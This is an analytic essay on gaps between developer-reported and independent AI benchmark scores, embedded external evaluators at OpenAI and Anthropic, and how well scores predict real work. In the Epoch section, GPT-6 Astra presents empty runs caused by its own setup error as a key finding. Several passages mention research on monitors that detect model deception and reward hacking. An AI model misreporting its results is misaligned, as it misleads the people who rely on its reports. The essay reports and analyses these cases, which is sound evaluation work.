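Across the 194 pairs, the developer's score was on average 5.0 points higher than the independent one, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. Some very large gaps raise the average, so many pairs differ by less. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives the example of MiMo-V2-Flash's score on GPQA Diamond, which was 83.7% according to its developer and 83.5% according to Artificial Analysis. It describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the overall average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0.

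The interval is probably also too narrow, because the pairs come from only 15 benchmarks and a difference in setup on one benchmark can affect every model tested on it. When the documentation was incomplete, a language model judged whether the two setups were alike, so some of the five points may come from mismatched setups. Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models when a model has several variants. The data end in March 2026, before any of the current flagship models came out.

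LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* compares developers' coding claims with independent tests, community results and votes for 49 models. The correlation is 0.79, so developers' figures are a fairly good guide to which models are better at coding. But the correlation can't show whether the scores are too high, because it would stay the same if every developer added ten points to its scores.

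The rule of thumb of a 5-to-20-point gap is an exaggeration. Donahue's average is at the bottom of that range, and the gaps on GPQA Diamond are below three points. Subtracting ten points from every launch score wouldn't help, because it would penalise the developers whose figures are accurate.

### Gaps between recent scores

Comparable developer and independent scores are hard to find for the newest models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5, while Vals AI measured 85.0% for the newer Fable 5.1. The Vals AI score also includes answers from fallback models.

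GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether developers' scores match independent ones. OpenAI's launch table lists 99.99%. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with the provider adapter, but its result with the standard setup was 37 points below OpenAI's figure.

On SWE-bench Pro, the best developer-reported score in October was 28 points above the top score on Scale AI's public leaderboard, but the two scores belong to different models, so the gap can't show whether either developer exaggerated. Even if a single model had two very different scores, it would make sense to compare the test setups before accusing a developer of exaggeration, because Cursor's restrictions alone lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14 points.

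### The disputes over o3 and Llama 4

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested o3 after its release in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. According to CodingMall, a software company's site, reviewers suggested that OpenAI had used more computing power, different test conditions, and possibly settings that customers could not get. Any of these could produce a gap without OpenAI's claim being false. Still, customers who bought access to o3 because of the announcement got a model that solved less than half the announced share of problems in Epoch AI's test.

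OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI disclosed this only after the o3 announcement. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, many academics who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. The secrecy was a serious mistake, because readers can only allow for a conflict of interest if they know about it. But Epoch AI later published a score that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that the money didn't influence its measurements.

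In April 2025 Meta promoted the Arena rating of a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but developers could download only a different version. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), a blog post, argues that a leaderboard means something only if companies release the version they tested. Meta acknowledged that the versions differed but denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

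The useful check was to test the model that people could download. An outside test of the same Arena entry would not have exposed the problem, because the votes were real and the rating was presumably correct for the version that visitors saw. Epoch AI tested the downloadable model on GPQA Diamond. Llama 4 had the largest positive difference of the eight, but at 2.8 points it was well within the margin. So a developer's score can be close to accurate on one benchmark even when its score on another is badly misleading.

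### How accurate scores can mislead

Developers choose which results to publish. Baack et al. (2026) point out that companies probably run more benchmarks than they include in launch announcements, and that the selection emphasises the model's strengths. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes that developers have dozens of benchmarks to pick from.

Developers can make a model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report, even if every score is accurate. Suppose two models have the same average score across 40 benchmarks, but the difference between their scores varies from one benchmark to another with a standard deviation of five points. If one developer publishes only the ten results most favourable to its model, that model will appear to lead by about 6.4 points on average.

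The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger effect when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, in spring 2026. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, in DeepSeek's own data. In CAISI's evaluations, some of which use non-public benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old.

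Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that CAISI used 16 benchmarks to place 35 models on one scale, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. DeepSeek V4 Pro was rated 800, plus or minus 28, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. If the scale works like chess ratings, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have a 24% chance of solving a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time. On PortBench, a programming benchmark that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

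CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, which makes a poor setup a less likely explanation for the difference between their results. Doolpa's explanation is that DeepSeek chose benchmarks on which its model scored close to American models. Training aimed at public benchmarks would produce the same pattern, and the overall ratings can't show which explanation is correct. CAISI's choice of benchmarks also affects the result, and CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in showing an American lead. But it did publish results in DeepSeek's favour, including that the model was cheaper to use on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in the comparison.

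The case doesn't show that Chinese developers exaggerate more than American ones. The difference between the two groups in Donahue's pairs was not statistically significant. His estimates of the American lead range from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method, and the smallest uses only third-party scores.

Rivals' scores are another weak point of launch tables. Companies usually copy them from public leaderboards, where the setup may be different. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement, which OpenAI published on September 3, withdrew and put back online about two hours later. The first version listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% (36 of 41 problems) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The republished version listed it at 78% (32 problems), and by the next day the figure was 83% (34 problems). Astra's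 own score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 went from about 10 points to almost 20 and then to about 15.

Astra's hallucination rate, on a test that OpenAI designed, dropped from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Some changes helped Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. This is plausible because the changes went in both directions, but the comparison in the table on September 3 was different from the one on September 4.

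OpenAI's announcement also states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the highest of several scores is partly luck. If a model does equally well at six effort settings, and chance moves each measured score by about two points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 2.5 points above the model's true level on average. An equally good rival scored on a single run would then appear about 2.5 points worse on average. A developer can avoid this by choosing the effort setting on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

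A developer can also combine many attempts into one answer, such as by submitting the model's most frequent answer. Epoch AI mentions this as a way to inflate GPQA Diamond scores but found no sign of it in the eight scores it checked. The method is legitimate if customers can use it too and the developer discloses it.

Developers sometimes report scores from setups that nobody outside the company can buy. OpenAI briefly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's listed score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then considered restoring the lower figure, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that it doesn't sell for that model. Here the mistake made Sol, the older model, look better and Astra's progress look smaller.

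Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are common because the model version, settings and grader often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford complained that Astra's technical documentation gives barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a drop from 4.2% to 2% is more than chance.

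### What evaluators depend on

Outside evaluators need developers' cooperation, especially before a release. Vals AI published results for Fable 5.1 on the day Anthropic released it, which suggests that Vals AI had early access. An evaluator without early access has to publish later, when fewer people are paying attention. Evaluators could therefore hold back criticism for fear of losing access, even if developers don't pay them.

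METR has received access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Epoch AI relies mainly on grants and donations but also does some commissioned work on benchmarks. It publishes full records of most of its own runs, including the model's answers and how the grader scored them, so that others can check its results. It can't do this for the private problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI paid for, so readers have to trust Epoch AI most on those results.

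In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside the companies. These arrangements cover safety and the pace of AI research rather than the scores published at a model's launch, but they show what terms outside testers can get. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because the model can cause harm inside the company well before then. Such a test also misses weaknesses in the company's own monitoring.

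Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require certain redactions.

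The terms had been stricter when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of their method after its comments. They may still have written more cautiously because they knew the company could block publication.

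### METR's redacted report

METR had deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

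Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the conditions under which METR worked at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

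The public evidence comes from benchmark scores. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR estimated that scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

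Internal access changed the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to about 1.9 with results from recent internal models. Outsiders who can test only released models would have missed this. METR's report is stronger than a company's statement about itself, but so much of the evidence is secret that outsiders can't check its conclusion properly and have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

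Comparing Anthropic's public and private statements shows why someone should see both. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was literally true of that estimate, but "about two" would have told readers more.

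In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The terms differ between organisations.

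Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement, under which Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December studying how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls the wording of its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce will get access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results for such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

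Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with OpenAI, for which Apollo has a team of six. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

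In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but critics say these terms fall well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

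None of these agreements assigns an outsider to check the table of scores that a developer publishes at launch. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run every benchmark that a developer reports at a release. Such an organisation should not depend on any single funder, and AI companies should have no seats on its board. Developers could also give it their private tests to run on competitors' models without publishing the questions. OpenAI's hallucination test would be a good candidate, because outsiders currently cannot repeat it. However, the organisation would need the models before their release, so developers would still control its access unless a law or a binding agreement required them to provide it.

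## How well scores predict real work

A model's score can poorly predict how much useful work it will do, even if the score is free of leaks, cheating and flattering settings. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), began by saying that the real-world meaning of benchmark results "remains unclear". Since then, several groups have graded models on work that people were paid to do. AI companies have counted how often agents finish tasks that the companies' own researchers give them, and METR has timed programmers working with and without AI.

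### How a job differs from a benchmark

A benchmark task has to make sense to someone new to it, so its instructions and files contain everything needed. Employees also rely on unwritten knowledge, such as why a colleague chose an odd file format. When METR tested the effect of such knowledge on issues from its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the staff who maintained the code. An agent also lacks this knowledge unless someone provides it.

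Jobs also have vaguer goals than benchmark tasks, which need a fixed standard for grading. A manager who asks for a clearer chart may not know what she wants until she sees the first draft.

Real work is also harder to check, because somebody has to read the result, while a benchmark's grader may take seconds. After OpenAI released its collection of AI-written mathematics in October 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others on the same day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent that writes faster than people can check may add little to what a team finishes. METR found in its tests of judgment that models are also weaker where success is hard to define. Newsroom America reports that this result did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist.

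Jobs can be easier for AI than benchmarks in some ways. In a job, a person can answer an agent's questions and correct it halfway through, which most benchmarks don't allow.

### Comparing models with paid professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work, and each task takes a person about seven hours on average. In one, a manufacturing engineer has to design a jig for a cable-spooling truck and prepare a presentation about it. Other experts from the same occupation compare the model's output with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or whether they are equally good.

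In the first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5's in 38.8%. By March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Because these figures include ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%; if one comparison in five were a tie, it would score 60%. The experts agreed with one another only about 71% of the time.

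A GDPval score of 83% doesn't mean that a model can do 83% of a job, because in the test the prompt supplies the context, the model gets one attempt, and nobody changes the brief along the way. Kan and colleagues also object to selecting occupations by their share of the economy, because many tasks can't justify the price of a frontier model. Their objection is sensible if the aim is to track where the strongest models will matter, but GDPval's wider coverage is more useful to someone asking about office work in general.

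The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game development. The projects took the freelancers an average of about 29 hours each. Human graders compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

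GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the freelance projects. The scores date from within about a month of each other, and both tests use real professional work. The freelance projects are about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and many involve video or three-dimensional models, which GPT-5 was bad at producing. GDPval leans towards documents, spreadsheets and slides. A model can be much better at some kinds of real work than others, so a buyer needs a test that resembles the buyer's own work.

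Freelance scores rose sharply within a year. In November 2026, Anthropic listed a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or nearly 100 projects, compared with about six for Manus a year earlier. Anthropic reported this figure for its own model, but no plausible difference in setup or grading explains an increase that large. Models still failed most of the projects, and a client can't tell in advance which ones they will fail.

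### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The tasks fall into five categories and include designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judges the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% means it would be fine to hand the task over to the model.

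Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores in October 2026, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for changes on every task.

In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader that only checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report might well have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

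Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, because the models may be meeting the easier criteria. Proposing a research direction, for instance, is easier than turning it into an experiment that somebody can run. The remaining 35% could therefore take more than half the total effort. That gap could also close quickly, as it did for a basic chart-making task that Epoch AI removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

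The employee standard may be somewhat strict, since people's first drafts also come back with corrections. Scoring those drafts on the rubric would show how far the models are from an ordinary colleague. But the kind of error matters as much as the number. A manager would worry more about an employee who mistook a broken setup for a discovery than about one who chose the wrong font.

In November, Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Again, none met the employee standard. The index does seem useful for finding strong candidates, since the October leaders also ranked near the top of it, but ranking first doesn't show whether people can leave a model to do a task unsupervised.

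### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Tests like Epoch AI's cover few tasks. An AI company can look at thousands, because its researchers use coding agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimates success using an AI classifier that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

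Excluding tasks with unclear outcomes could greatly inflate the success rate. If one task in five had an unclear outcome and all of those were failures, a reported success rate of 46% would really be 37%. The remaining tasks are also the easiest to verify, so the data share some of the bias of benchmarks.

In the September report, a task could count as a success even if a person helped the agent, and more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. OpenAI published a second report on November 18 with an updated method and estimates of how often agents succeed without intervention. For two-to-four-hour tasks, this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

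OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures are consistent with that claim only if the human gives quite a lot of direction, since agents working alone failed about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a day.

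The rate also depends on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The other 75% includes tasks that agents completed with some human help, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overstates the problem when it calls this a 75% failure rate.

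This variation makes the trend hard to interpret. If researchers delegate equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the overall success rate is 52%. If they learn from experience and delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to 65.5%, although the agents are no better at either. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign. Such changes could also lower the success rate, since the September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. The agents' real improvement could therefore be smaller or larger than the figures indicate.

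OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving its newest model the tasks that researchers delegated in March. That would mean building a benchmark, because OpenAI would need to save the files as they were in March, write down the context and set a grading method.

Usage figures are even weaker evidence of results. In October the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing per day at list prices, and the average researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, according to The Rundown AI. Both numbers rise even when an agent repeats work without making progress. OpenAI's September report offers better evidence. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another human-run channel, so people seem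 to be getting answers from agents that they used to get from colleagues.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment. When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other companies publish less than OpenAI or measure something else, so the following results can't be compared with its 46%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings used in the estimate.

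### Naam's case against benchmark-based horizons

Ramez Naam used the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons at an 80% success rate. He found that these were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work with matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest model available on September 1, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

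The fairer of these ratios are 33 and 41, because they compare the same models on both sides. The larger ones compare the best model from any company with what OpenAI and Google achieved using their own models. Naam addresses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, but he can't test it because Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, and he criticises the company for that.

His choice of an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. METR's formula for the time horizon can be applied to OpenAI's published success rates, taking three hours as a rough midpoint for the shorter tasks and six for the longer ones (2.8 and 5.7, to be exact, on the formula's logarithmic scale):

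| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is crude because each curve has only two data points and the 80% horizons lie far below the range of the data. Still, the October result is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. The 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer, was 11.3 hours, about five times OpenAI's 50% horizon for October. That is a large gap but far smaller than a factor of 33.

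Impossible tasks may explain much of the difference between the two thresholds. Some requests will fail with any agent, because it lacks access to a system or the researcher changes her mind. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are like this. The agent must then complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.7 in METR's formula, this cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length, but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any useful length. METR repairs or removes broken tasks, so they don't lower its horizons. Naam could fairly answer that impossible requests are part of real work, and that a good agent should at least recognise them.

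Another possible difference is that OpenAI's time estimates describe researchers who know the code well, while METR times newcomers. If so, this would be enough to explain the fivefold gap at 50%, since METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. This is a guess, because OpenAI's description refers only to the time "a human" would take. Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's costlier tasks give results closer to OpenAI's, which also suggests that the choice of tasks causes part of the gap.

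Finally, the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, since METR trusted even its 50% horizons only up to 16 hours. Converting Epoch index scores to horizons also adds error. If five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the horizon, a model rated five points too high gets a horizon twice as long as it should.

Naam's criticism is therefore stronger against people who extend METR's trend line than against METR's measurements. AI 2027, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, gives horizons more than 100 times as long as the companies' internal ones, and the objections above probably can't account for a gap that large. He is also right that most employers care about reliability. Someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a task needs it to succeed much more often than half the time, and the internal data show very little progress at those higher success rates since March.

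### Timing programmers with and without AI

Success rates leave out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting results. A randomised trial includes that time. In METR's first trial, from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

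With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The models did well on coding benchmarks at the time, but these developers already knew what to change and gained little from a first draft that they had to check and repair. The result is now dated because the models are old. It also comes from a small group working on code they knew unusually well, so it was never good evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar programs.

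The more lasting finding from METR's trial is that the developers misjudged their own speed. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier agents. That shows how much the researchers value the agents, but it is weak evidence of how much time the agents save, because the researchers may be misjudging their speed as METR's developers did.

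METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because it had trouble getting the people and tasks that AI helps most into the trial.

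Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR was also paying $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. This can make the measured time saving too small. For example, if AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 25% overall. If developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving would be only 17%.

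Agents that work in the background also make tasks harder to time. A developer can start one, turn to a second task and come back an hour later, and it isn't obvious how much of that hour to count toward the first. At OpenAI, more than two thirds of researchers now run at least four agents at once at the busiest point of an average day, so a trial that times tasks one after another would no longer reflect how they work.
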